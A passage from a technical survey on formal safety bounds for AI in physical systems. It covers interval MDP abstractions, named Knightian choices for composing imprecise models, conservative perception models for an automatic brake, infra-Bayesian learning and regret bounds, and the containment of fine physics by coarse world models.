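| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 1,100 GB | 0.24 GB |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 70,400 GB | 2.3 GB |

The seven-dimensional model has over two million cells, but only eight per coordinate. Even without a controller, bounding the system's behaviour over ten steps took almost four hours. Wooding and Lavaei report a case study with 14 dimensions, where even two cells per coordinate would make 16,384 cells. In practice, a grid can be fairly fine in three or four dimensions but has to be coarse in seven or more.

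For models that fit in memory, the worst-case calculation is fast. Mathiesen and colleagues compared tools on 35 interval MDPs, the largest with tens of millions of transitions. Their program computed 200 steps on that model in 30 seconds on a graphics card, while the established tool PRISM took 1,235 seconds.

### What has to be right

Even if the rule and the disturbance distribution are correct, the bound depends on the software that builds the table. The most serious mistake is a reachable set that is too small. Suppose a bug shrinks the tank's fourth reachable set from "82 to 91" to "82 to 90". The set no longer touches the harmful cell, so the upper probability of harm from the 80s drops from 0.4 to 0.2. But a tank just below 90 degrees overheats in the next hour with a probability of almost 0.25, so the new upper probability is too low, and no later step would reveal the error.

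Numerical errors in calculating the probabilities can also make the bounds wrong. According to *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, the tool IMPaCT uses numerical optimisation and Monte Carlo integration, which averages over random samples. If the optimiser misses the true minimum or maximum, the interval is too narrow, and the Monte Carlo average has a random error. On one benchmark, IMPaCT returned no valid number for any state, which was easy to notice, but a slightly wrong number would be hard to detect.

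Computers also introduce rounding errors, which in the value iteration are usually tiny compared with a limit such as one in 10,000. They matter more when the software tests whether a reachable set touches a cell, because one wrong result can change a limit by the whole probability of a disturbance region. Gray and colleagues avoid this problem by always rounding outwards, so rounding can only enlarge a set. Mathiesen and colleagues let users replace rounded decimals with exact fractions, at least for the value iteration.

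The last requirement is the earlier rule that a cell counts as harmful if it contains any harmful state. Suppose the tank's seal melts at 87 degrees, but an engineer calls the 80s harmless because their midpoint is 85. The model would then give a tank in the 70s no chance of harm in the next hour, although the true probability is almost 0.15 for a tank just below 80 degrees. Following the rule raises the limit to 0.6, and moving the cell boundary to 87 degrees gives a better limit. Gracia and Lahijanian put every harmful state, and everything outside the grid, into one cell that the system can never leave. They count a cell as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside it.

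## What happens when imprecise models are combined?

Engineers usually build a large world model from parts. For a chemical plant, they might model the tank, the valves, the weather and the control software separately, then join the models. ARIA therefore wants a language in which models combine reliably. Even if every part's credal set includes what that part really does, the joined model can be wrong about how the parts depend on each other. If it leaves out a real dependence, the limit it gives can be too low. Allowing impossible dependences keeps the limit valid but may make it useless.

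### One unknown or two

Liell-Cock and Staton illustrate the problem with three outcomes: red, green and blue. If a fair coin lands heads, the result is red or green, and if it lands tails, the result is red or blue. In both cases, a draw from an urn with unknown contents determines whether the result is red.

In the shared version, both branches use the same draw. If the draw gives red with unknown probability q, green and blue each have probability (1 − q)/2. In the separate version, each branch has its own urn, with unknown probabilities q₁ and q₂ of red. Green then has probability (1 − q₁)/2 and blue (1 − q₂)/2.

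| | One shared unknown | Two separate unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| P(red) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| P(green) | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| P(blue) | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| P(green) − P(blue) | exactly 0 | −1/2 to 1/2 |

The two cases give the same interval for each colour but different credal sets. With a shared unknown, the set is a line segment from certain red to an even chance of green or blue. With separate unknowns, it is a quadrilateral that has those endpoints as two of its corners. The other two are an even chance of red or green and an even chance of red or blue.

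### Why convex sets are not enough

Since the two credal sets differ, it might seem enough to store the whole set instead of the intervals. But this fails once people rearrange programs. Liell-Cock and Staton want three rules to hold, as they do for programs that use only ordinary chance:

1. Two steps can swap places if neither uses the other's result.
2. Anyone can add or remove a step whose result is never used.
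3. If both branches begin with the same step, that step can move in front of the branching, and back again.

With these rules, engineers can draw a model as a diagram of connected boxes and don't have to decide which of two unconnected boxes runs first.

The rules also turn the shared version into the separate one. The shared version draws from the urn and then tosses the coin. Rule 1 puts the toss first, and rule 3 moves the draw into each branch. Both branches now contain the instruction "draw from an unknown urn", with no record that this was once a single draw. Rule 2 adds an unused second draw to each branch, and rule 3 moves both draws back to the front, which gives a program with two separate urns.

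Any model that obeys all three rules must therefore treat the two versions as equal, although their credal sets differ. The usual way of chaining convex sets avoids equating them by breaking rule 1. If the coin is flipped first, the unknown choice may depend on how it lands, so the line segment grows into the quadrilateral. Mathematicians call this dependence on order non-commutativity.

### Naming each unknown choice

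Liell-Cock and Staton fix this by naming each Knightian choice. Two draws are the same choice if they share a name, even in different branches, and separate choices otherwise. When the draw moves into the two branches, both copies keep the name a₁. The program therefore stays different from one that uses a₁ after heads and a₂ after tails, and all three rules hold.

A program with named choices amounts to a table with one row for each way of settling the choices, where each row is an ordinary distribution. The shared version has two rows and the separate version has four. The credal set contains all mixtures of the rows.

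Their first main theorem is that naming never makes the bounds looser. Engineers can join the parts with the names intact and then work out the credal set, or they can work out a set for each part and chain the sets. The first method's set always lies inside the second's, because chaining lets the unknowns in a later part take different values after each result of the earlier part, while a named choice must be the same after all of them.

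The names matter because tables with the same credal set can give different results inside a larger program. For example, one program outputs green if choice a is true and blue if it is false, and another does the reverse. Each allows every mixture of green and blue. A larger program could contain one of them and toss a coin to decide whether to output the colour or reveal whether a was true. "Green" and "true" would always have the same probability if it contained the first program, but their probabilities could differ by up to 1/2 if it contained the second.

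The maximality theorem shows that this happens whenever two tables differ. Any simpler version of the theory that treats such programs as equal must therefore either equate programs with different credal sets or give up some of the rules for combining and rearranging programs. The theorems cover programs with finitely many outcomes and no open-ended loops.

Other researchers have since developed the idea. In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) draw programs as boxes and wires, with extra wires for the unknown choices. For a version in which every value is yes or no, they give a complete list of rules for turning any diagram into any other with the same meaning. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) uses named choices in a general theory of connected systems. Gürtler and Kaminski's programming language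 *noDice* (2026) keeps convex sets and unnamed choices, so it does not allow free reordering.

### When an unknown can be shared

Giving two unknowns the same name tightens the bound, but the bound is correct only if they really are the same unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) turn their theory into a working language in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, and one of their examples shows how much the names matter. A robot must pass through a middle point to get from its start to its goal. It makes two attempts to move forward, each with its own named unknown and a probability of success between 0.6 and 0.9. After both attempts, the probability that the robot is at the middle point is at most 0.48.

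The limit of 0.48 assumes that the second attempt has the same chance of success wherever the robot is. Suppose instead that the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.9 from the start but 0.6 from the middle. The robot ends at the middle point with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. All three success rates lie in the permitted range, but the result exceeds 0.48. The adversary in an interval MDP can choose separately for each position, so its limit is 0.60. To get the same limit with named choices, engineers must give the second attempt a different name for each position.

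Coarse models usually need this extra freedom, because the details hidden in a cell may depend on earlier chance events. The safe approach is to use a new name for each history of coarse states, which gives the same bounds as chaining convex sets. Sharing a name needs a physical reason, such as a drone having the same mass throughout its flight.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar distinction between two kinds of adversary. An adaptive adversary sees the random outcomes before choosing, while an oblivious one fixes all its choices in advance. In the paper's example, a computer has two pages of memory and keeps one in a fast cache. Whenever the adversary requests the other page, the computer fetches it and then picks at random which page to keep. An adaptive adversary can always request the missing page, so it can make ten requests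 in a row miss the cache with probability 1. For an oblivious adversary, the probability is 1/1,024.

Against an oblivious adversary, a coin toss and an unrelated choice can swap places, but information about the coin can still leak. Chen and colleagues' adversary reads its choices in order from a prepared list. If the program uses an extra entry only after tails, the next choice comes from a different place on the list, so it can depend on the coin. Their logic therefore tracks which random outcomes may have leaked. Named choices avoid this leak because the program finds each choice by name, not by its position on a list. But neither method covers a hacker who can watch the plant and respond, unless the model gives the hacker a separate choice for each thing they might see.

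### Harm with the AI and without it

Dalrymple's sample specification compares harm with and without the AI. Such a comparison must use the same unknowns in both runs. Named choices can ensure this, and the three colours show how large the error can be when the unknowns differ. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a plant runs with the AI or without it. Green means harm with the AI, blue means harm without it, and red means no harm. Only an earthquake can cause harm, and the AI cannot influence the earthquake, whose probability is unknown.

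If both branches share the unknown, green and blue have the same probability, so the AI adds no risk. If each branch has its own unknown, green can be more probable than blue by up to 1/2. Each branch runs only half the time, so a difference of 1/2 would mean the AI raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1. The AI would fail the specification because of a modelling mistake, even though it does nothing dangerous.

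The two runs must also share their chance events, because the specification compares what happens to the same person in each. Suppose a valve fails and injures someone with probability 0.01, whatever the controller does. If the model draws separately for each run, the probability that the person is harmed only in the run with the AI is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which is 99 times the limit of one in 10,000. The model should therefore draw once and use the result in both runs.

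Some unknowns do need separate names. If human operators pay less attention when an AI is in charge, they may behave differently in the two runs. Treating their behaviour in both runs as the same unknown could hide a risk that the AI creates.

Even when the names are right, software can lose the connection between uses of the same unknown while calculating bounds. The language from Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper finds exact bounds by trying every extreme setting of the named choices, so each new yes-or-no choice doubles the work. According to the paper, no method can avoid this growth in general. The paper also offers a quick method that replaces each unknown probability with the interval from 0 to 1. Its bounds are valid, but it may give the same unknown different values in different branches. If green scores 10 points and blue scores −10, the shared version has an expected score of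 exactly 0, but the quick method gives a range from −5 to 5.

Liell-Cock and Staton also provide a search that gradually adjusts the unknowns to look for the worst case. It can stop at a setting that is not the worst, so it does not prove a bound. When they tested it on urns with increasing numbers of colours, it was accurate only up to nine colours.

### Parts whose dependence is unknown

Names show which unknowns the parts share, but the parts' random draws can also be correlated. When Liell-Cock and Staton place two parts side by side, they assume that the random draws in one are independent of those in the other once the named choices are fixed. This assumption may be wrong for components that different teams built and tested separately.

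Suppose a tank has two safety valves, and either one can prevent a rupture. Each fails when needed with probability at most 0.01.

| | If failures are independent | If the dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves fail | at most 0.0001 | at most 0.01 |
| At least one valve fails | at most 0.0199 | at most 0.02 |

With unknown dependence, the sound limits for two failures A and B are:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

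P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The second limit is called the union bound. Here it is only slightly higher than the figure for independent failures, so engineers can safely add up small risks from components that must all work. But adding a backup valve doesn't lower the first limit, because the two valves might always fail together. Engineers need evidence that the failures are independent before they can claim the lower figure of 0.0001.

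Testing each valve separately does not provide this evidence. Suppose both valves work perfectly in mild weather but freeze on the coldest 1% of days. Each valve then fails with probability 0.01, and the probability that both fail is also 0.01. The upper bound of 0.0001 would be correct if, in every kind of weather, each valve failed with probability at most 0.01 and the failures were independent. The probability that both fail would then be at most 0.0001 in each kind of weather, and therefore at most 0.0001 overall, however likely cold weather was.

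If engineers can't establish independence, they can treat the two valves as one component. Its credal set contains every joint distribution that satisfies the limits for each valve, including those in which the valves always fail together. Other evidence, such as a limit on how often the valves freeze, can narrow the set.

### Two cars at a crossing

Even when the parts are independent, a model's format can lose that information. Moggi, Taha and Thunberg, in *Sound Over-Approximation of Probabilities*, consider two cars approaching a crossing on different roads. Each starts between 14.9 and 15.1 metres from the crossing, with unknown probabilities for the positions in this range. Each car's speed is constant and drawn uniformly and independently from 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second. The cars collide if both are within half a metre of the crossing at the same moment.

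A computer needs a finite description of this mixture of chance and Knightian uncertainty. Moggi and colleagues examine finite lattices of interval probabilities. Each lattice is a collection of tables, ordered by how much they allow. Each table gives a lower and an upper probability for every box on a grid, where a box specifies both cars' positions and speeds to within a small range.

Suppose the grid divides the starting positions into ten ranges and the speeds into ten. Consider a box in which both cars have the same position range and the same speed range. If both cars start in that position range, they have a 1/100 chance of being in this box, so the table must allow the box a probability of at least 1/100. There are 100 such boxes, one for each combination of position and speed, and the table also allows all of them to have probability 1/100 at once. The cars are then certain to share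 a position range and a speed range. Their exact positions and speeds can also be equal, in which case they reach the crossing together and collide.

The speeds actually fall in the same range with probability only 1/10, wherever the cars start. The table combines worst cases from different starting positions, although each car starts at only one. A finer grid doesn't help, because m ranges of each kind give m² matching boxes. Each box can have probability 1/m², so their total can again be 1.

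Moggi and colleagues give the true maximum probability of a collision as 0.862, but they calculate it for cars that start 15.9 metres away, outside their stated range. At 14.9 metres, the same formula gives about 0.89. The interval limit of 1 is not much higher, because these cars usually collide. But if a collision required both cars to be within 5 centimetres of the crossing, the true maximum would be about 0.13, and the interval limit would still be 1.

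A better description keeps several tables instead of merging them, so it can treat starting positions separately. Moggi and colleagues state without proof that finite lattices of this kind can come as close to the true probability as desired. The backward calculation used for interval MDPs also avoids this particular loss, because it gives a separate limit for each starting box. Engineers can therefore average over the speeds for each pair of positions before taking the worst pair.

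### An automatic brake

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, prove a composition theorem for a system that contains a neural network. In their case study, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The network takes camera images and outputs whether it detects the obstacle, and the controller then sets how hard the car brakes.

They divide the system into two models. The model of the car and its controller has no probabilities and includes every next state that the car could reach after a detection or a missed detection. The perception model gives an interval for the probability of detection at each range of distances, and they build it in three steps:

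1. They divide the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, they use test data to calculate a confidence interval for the average probability of detection.
3. They widen the interval to cover changes in this probability within the bin, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

The second step uses the union bound. With 50 bins, 95% overall confidence requires 99.9% confidence for each interval. This works regardless of how the errors in different bins are related.

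The third step is needed because containment must hold for every distance, not just on average. In one of their simulations, the probability of detection is 0.62 at 30 metres, 0.50 at 35 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. With plenty of data, a confidence interval for the bin from 30 to 40 metres would lie close to 0.50 and exclude both 0.62 and 0.38.

The theorem states that if the car model includes every possible next state and the widening is large enough, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies within the combined model's bounds, at the chosen level of confidence. The proof covers a single step. The detection interval contains the true probability, and the car model contains the true response to either detection result, so together they contain the true distribution over next states.

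Combining the models is easier here than for the two valves because only perception involves chance. But whether the network detects the obstacle in one image can still depend on whether it did in the last, and the proof assumes that the probability of detection depends only on the car's current state. If the network misses the obstacle half the time, the probability of ten misses in a row is 1/1,024 when misses are independent, but could be 1/2 when dirt on the lens causes them. The data also cannot guarantee that the widening is large enough. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that their fitted curve captures the variation within each bin, and leave a theoretical study of this assumption to future work.

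They tested the method with a simulated detector whose true probabilities they knew, and with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. For CARLA, they collected 181,000 perception results from 500 runs at 6 metres per second. They then tested the automatic brake in another 500 runs, with the car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true probability of a crash is between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

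The full method's bounds contained this whole range for every bin width tested. Without the widening step, the bounds were correct only for small bins. An earlier method, which uses the measured detection rates without allowing for statistical error, never gave correct bounds.

These results support the theorem, but very wide bounds would pass the same test. In the experiment with the simulated detector, Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds for wide bins as "quite conservative". The bounds in that experiment still contained the measured safety probability when the researchers reduced the widening to 70% of its full size, so some of the widening was unnecessary there.

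## What does infra-Bayesianism add?

In the methods described so far, engineers fix the sets of distributions before the system runs. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way for an agent to learn from experience which sets are correct. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, began publishing it in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to a known weakness of Bayesian learning, and describes its applications to groups of agents, and to agents that are part of the world they model, as more speculative.

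### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list, then raises the probability of those that predict the data well. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that the true environment is on the list, a condition called realizability.

Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, with both equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the learner's odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of 3/4. It would pay 70 pence for a bet that pays one pound on heads, although the bet is worth only 50 pence. More tosses don't help, because the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. As the lead changes, the learner switches between being nearly certain of 3/4 and nearly certain of 1/4.

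Adding "fair" to the list solves the problem for the coin, but nobody can list an exact description of the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that such a description would need astronomically many states, and that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. The world also contains the agent, so a complete hypothesis would have to model the agent too.

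### Hypotheses about part of the world

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state some regularities and leave everything else open. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis M gives each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe next. An environment is consistent with M if:

for every history h and every action a: the distribution of the next observation, given h and a, belongs to M(a)

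The member of the set that applies may change each time, and may depend on everything that has happened so far. M therefore stands for a set of environments, and the true one only has to be among them. For the coin, the hypothesis "the probability of heads is always between 1/4 and 3/4" is true, and it would stay true if someone kept swapping the coin for others within that range.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will split them between the beach and the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and of trips on the third road, and allows any split of the leisure trips.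 For any light settings, in the worst case, all the leisure drivers take whichever of their two roads has the longer average wait. The learner has to discover the two averages, but doesn't have to predict things that affect the split, such as the weather or which films are showing.

### Infradistributions and the update rule

Agents also have to revise their beliefs as they learn, and with credal sets this can lead to inconsistent plans. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, again provides an example. Someone draws a marble, and the player wins a pound if it is yellow. Otherwise, the player learns only that it is not yellow, bets on red or blue, and wins a pound if the bet is right.

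The plan to bet on blue wins if the marble is blue or yellow, which has probability exactly 2/3. The plan to bet on red wins if the marble is red or yellow, which could have probability as low as 1/3. Before the draw, a cautious player therefore plans to bet on blue.

Now suppose the player learns that the marble is not yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition each of its distributions separately. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3. The player compares the lower limits, 1/3 and 0, and switches to red. This replaces a plan that guaranteed 2/3 with one that guaranteed 1/3, even though the player knew from the start that the marble might not be yellow.

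They switch because the worst case for a bet on blue is now an urn with no blue marbles. Such an urn has 60 yellow marbles, so the player would probably have won before having to bet, but ordinary conditioning leaves out that earlier chance of winning.

An infradistribution keeps a record of it. For problems with finitely many outcomes, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an infradistribution as a set of elements that each combine a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. An element gives a payoff f the value:

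λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

The lower expectation of f is the smallest of these values over the set. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

When the agent observes an event, the update rule removes the outcomes that the event excludes and adds their expected payoff to b. It then shifts and rescales all the elements together so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has lower expectation 1.

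Let t be the unknown probability of blue, which lies between 0 and 2/3. After "not yellow", red keeps its weight of 1/3, blue keeps its weight of t, and the offset is 2/3 − t, the expected winnings from yellow. The two bets now have these values:

bet on red: 1/3 + (2/3 − t) = 1 − t, which is at least 1/3

bet on blue: t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3

These are the figures from before the draw, so the player keeps to the plan. (The final rescaling changes nothing in this example.)

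The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's beliefs now depend on its payoffs. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be 0, and red would be the better bet both before and after the draw. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals can therefore end up with different infradistributions. If the set has only one element, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Missing probability

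Kosoy and Appel's work on physicalism extends credal sets differently, using the homogeneous ultracontributions that ARIA's thesis cites. These are closed, convex sets of "contributions", which are distributions whose total probability may be less than 1. Like the sets of Mio and colleagues, they are downward-closed, so they include every reduced version of their members, including the zero contribution. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* calls these sets supracontributions.

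Such a set can allow a distribution to a degree. For example, if it contains a distribution scaled down to 10% but no larger version, it allows that distribution to degree 0.1. If the distribution gives a rupture probability of 0.5, the scaled version raises the upper probability of a rupture to only 0.05, whereas a credal set containing the distribution would have an upper probability of at least 0.5.

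Mio and colleagues used the missing probability to represent runs of a program that give no outcome. In the work on Newcombian problems, where someone predicts what the agent will do, it is the probability of a logical contradiction. In one of these problems, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause a million dollars in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. He sends a letter that says "either there are no termites and you will pay me $1,000, or there are termites and you will not pay", but only if this is true.

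An owner who would pay receives the letter whenever there are no termites, so they lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner who would refuse.

The model treats the blackmailer's prediction as Knightian uncertainty and lets the adversary choose it. Suppose the owner would pay, but the adversary chooses the prediction "will refuse". With probability 0.99 there are no termites, no letter arrives and the owner loses nothing. With probability 0.01 there are termites, the letter arrives and the owner pays, which contradicts the prediction. The model deletes this 0.01, leaving a contribution with total probability 0.99 and no loss. The adversary wants to maximize the owner's loss, so it does better by correctly predicting "will pay". The theory therefore gives the right expected losses, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, which makes refusing the better choice.

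Missing probability counts as harmless in a safety proof, so if engineers mistakenly treat a possible accident as a contradiction, the proved limit on risk can be lower than the true risk.

### What has been proved about learning

The theorems about learning compare an agent with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis. The maximin value of M is the highest expected reward that any action guarantees against the worst distribution in its set. Over T rounds:

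regret = T × (maximin value of M) − (expected total reward in the worst environment consistent with M)

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy proves that in her setting regret grows at most as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall falls to about a tenth.

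Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the environment does within it. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and picks the one with the highest maximin value. It then repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results are informative enough to narrow the set. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an action.
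- The restrictions are linear equations.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- The hypotheses have finitely many parameters, which enter the equations linearly.

The traffic example satisfies these conditions, but an interval such as "the probability of failure is between 0.01 and 0.05" does not, because it consists of inequalities. Kosoy explains that equations make the proof much easier, and that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. Her theorem therefore doesn't cover learning the intervals in a typical interval MDP.

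Appel and Kosoy's framework allows any credal sets. Their algorithm makes its forecasts with an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. If a hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies outside that hypothesis's set, its bettor reliably makes money. But the market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the forecasts must come close to the sets of the true hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error over any number of rounds stays below about 12 with 99% probability, where each round's error is a squared distance of at most 1. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward, which limits these overestimates.

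*New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the announcement of this work, links it to Garrabrant induction, which uses a similar market to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

An agent with good forecasts may still fail to learn, because it may have to take low-reward actions to distinguish two hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty with a "decision-estimation coefficient", the reward an agent can lose under hypotheses that it can't yet tell apart from its forecast. If the coefficient shrinks as a power of the forecasting error, and the forecasts improve fast enough, the agent can learn. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of the error, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

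They apply the theory to two kinds of problem. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and some geometric factors.

| Problem | Earlier regret bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's setting with Z parameters | Z²·√T | Z·√T |
| Decision process with S states, A actions and H steps per episode | H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | H·√(S³AT) |

In the second row, T counts episodes, and one factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different scale for the rewards. Cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes under the earlier bound and 100 times as many under the new one.

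The new bound can still be very large. For example, suppose an agent controls a tank with four states and two heater settings. It chooses a setting every hour, each episode lasts a day, and the total reward per day is between 0 and 1. If we ignore the missing factors, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about 7 million days. This is an upper bound, so an actual learner may do much better.

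Computation is a further obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for decision processes is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows as √T. The earlier method is efficient but learns more slowly.

These theorems are also weaker than a safety proof. They bound the average loss of reward, which can be small even if the agent causes several accidents while it learns. Each episode starts afresh, so the theorems do not cover an accident that permanently destroys the tank.

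### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that always plans for the worst may miss easy rewards. The 2026 paper on reinforcement learning agents tests this with the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The program handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When its infradistribution has a single element, it makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

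In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which pays out with a probability of at least 0.4. It does better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that are certain of particular wrong probabilities. This result is weak evidence for the theory, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever.

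The paper's "trap bandit" is a better test. One lever pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, pulling the better lever occasionally loses 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats that possibility as Knightian uncertainty. Regret here is the loss compared with an agent that knows the true world, a stricter standard than the maximin value.

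| True chance of a risky world | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution helps a lot when the prior is badly wrong, but it loses many points when the world is probably safe. 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times, at 0.4 points each.

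Appel and Kosoy address this kind of pessimism by giving the agent narrower hypotheses. If "safe" and "risky" are separate hypotheses, an agent with low regret on both must eventually take advantage of a safe world. But it can discover that the better lever is safe only by pulling it, and in a risky world it may lose 1,000 points by doing so. So the agent can become less pessimistic only by taking some of the risks its caution avoids.

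A related objection is that maximin sometimes gives no advice. Suppose the credal set allows an earthquake that destroys the plant whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero, so the rule cannot choose between them. Infra-Bayesianism can treat the earthquake as a separate hypothesis with an ordinary probability, which lowers the value of every policy in the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged. This works, but it requires a probability for the earthquake, and one reason for using credal sets was to avoid such numbers.

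### Coarse laws about a finer world

Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to learn which coarse laws are true. A coarse model can serve as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis about a finer world, and that world is consistent with the hypothesis if the containment condition holds for every cell and action. Infra-Bayesianism therefore offers no new test of whether a coarse bound holds for a finer system.

The agent doesn't have to choose a level of detail beforehand. Suppose one hypothesis about a heater setting puts the probability of a day without overheating between 0.90 and 1, another puts it between 0.97 and 0.99, and both are true. An agent that receives one point for each day without overheating, and has low regret on both hypotheses, will average at least about 0.97 points per day in the long run. Under Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret, an agent with low regret on any number of true hypotheses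 must do nearly as well as the best guarantee among them.

The guarantee still depends on having a true hypothesis that is narrow enough to be useful. The hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true, but its guarantee is vacuous. Kosoy and Appel hope that a manageable list of hypotheses will include informative laws true of the real world, but no theorem shows that it will. Data can't settle this either. If a coarse law leaves out a failure that happens only in rare fine states, the agent may collect years of data without visiting any of them.

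### The bridge transform

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is about the relation between physical states and computations. A learning agent usually has hypotheses about its own observations and actions, but a physical theory describes things like particles and fields, and does not specify which of them make up the agent. A "bridge rule" is needed to connect the two. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Kosoy discusses this problem in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

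In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a homogeneous ultracontribution over pairs of a physical state and a list of every program's output. The agent may not know these outputs because it hasn't had time to run the programs. The bridge transform determines which programs the physical world has run. It adds to each pair a set α of possible lists, which must include the pair's own list. A program counts as having run if every list in α gives it the same output.

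The test for a proposed α is to replace the actual list with another and delete the probability if the new list is not in α. The hypothesis must allow the result for every replacement.

For example, a program outputs 0 or 1, and under the hypothesis a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. If the output is 0 and the lamp is off, the set α = {0, 1} fails the test, because changing the output to 1 gives "output 1, lamp off", which the hypothesis rules out. The set α = {0} passes. The new output, 1, is not in α, so its probability is deleted, which leaves the zero contribution, and every ultracontribution contains that. Only {0} passes, so the program must have run. If the lamp were always off, {0, 1} would also pass, and we could not conclude that the program ran.

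Coarse-graining can hide a computation. If the physical description records that there is a lamp but not whether it is on, {0, 1} passes even when the lamp displays the output. But if the coarse description implies that a program has run, the fine description does too. This is because merging physical states before replacing the outputs gives the same result as merging them afterwards, so anything that passes in the fine description also passes in the coarse one.

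This property follows from the definition, but it is about which programs have run, so it cannot show that a model of a chemical plant includes everything the plant might do. Kosoy and Appel's larger hope is that an agent could use the transform to find itself within a physical theory. The regret bounds above do not apply to such agents.

The best-known objection to physicalism concerns the monotonicity principle. When the lamp is always off, both {0} and {0, 1} pass the test, so the adversary can suppose that the program ran. It can always suppose that more programs ran than the physical state requires. Consider an agent that wants to prevent a simulation of a person in pain. In the worst case the simulation runs whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to act. The theory therefore requires that an agent never prefer that fewer programs run, which conflicts with the common view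 that a life of pure suffering is worse than no life.

Kosoy has since proposed removing the principle by weakening the condition that links a hypothesis to its bridge transform. A hypothesis would then no longer have to allow for extra programs, and an agent could have a reason to prevent the simulation. But the proposal is a sketch, and the learning theorems don't cover it either.

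## Can a coarse model be shown to cover the real physics?

Every bound in the previous sections relies on the containment condition, which requires each fine state in a cell to induce a distribution that the coarse model allows. Engineers could check this condition for the queue and the heated tank because the fine models were mathematical. The fine states of a real tank are arrangements of its atoms, which nobody can list. To justify a bound for the real tank, engineers must either derive containment from the laws of physics or gather evidence that the coarse model is wide enough.

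### Six levels of world model

The safety ranking of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design |
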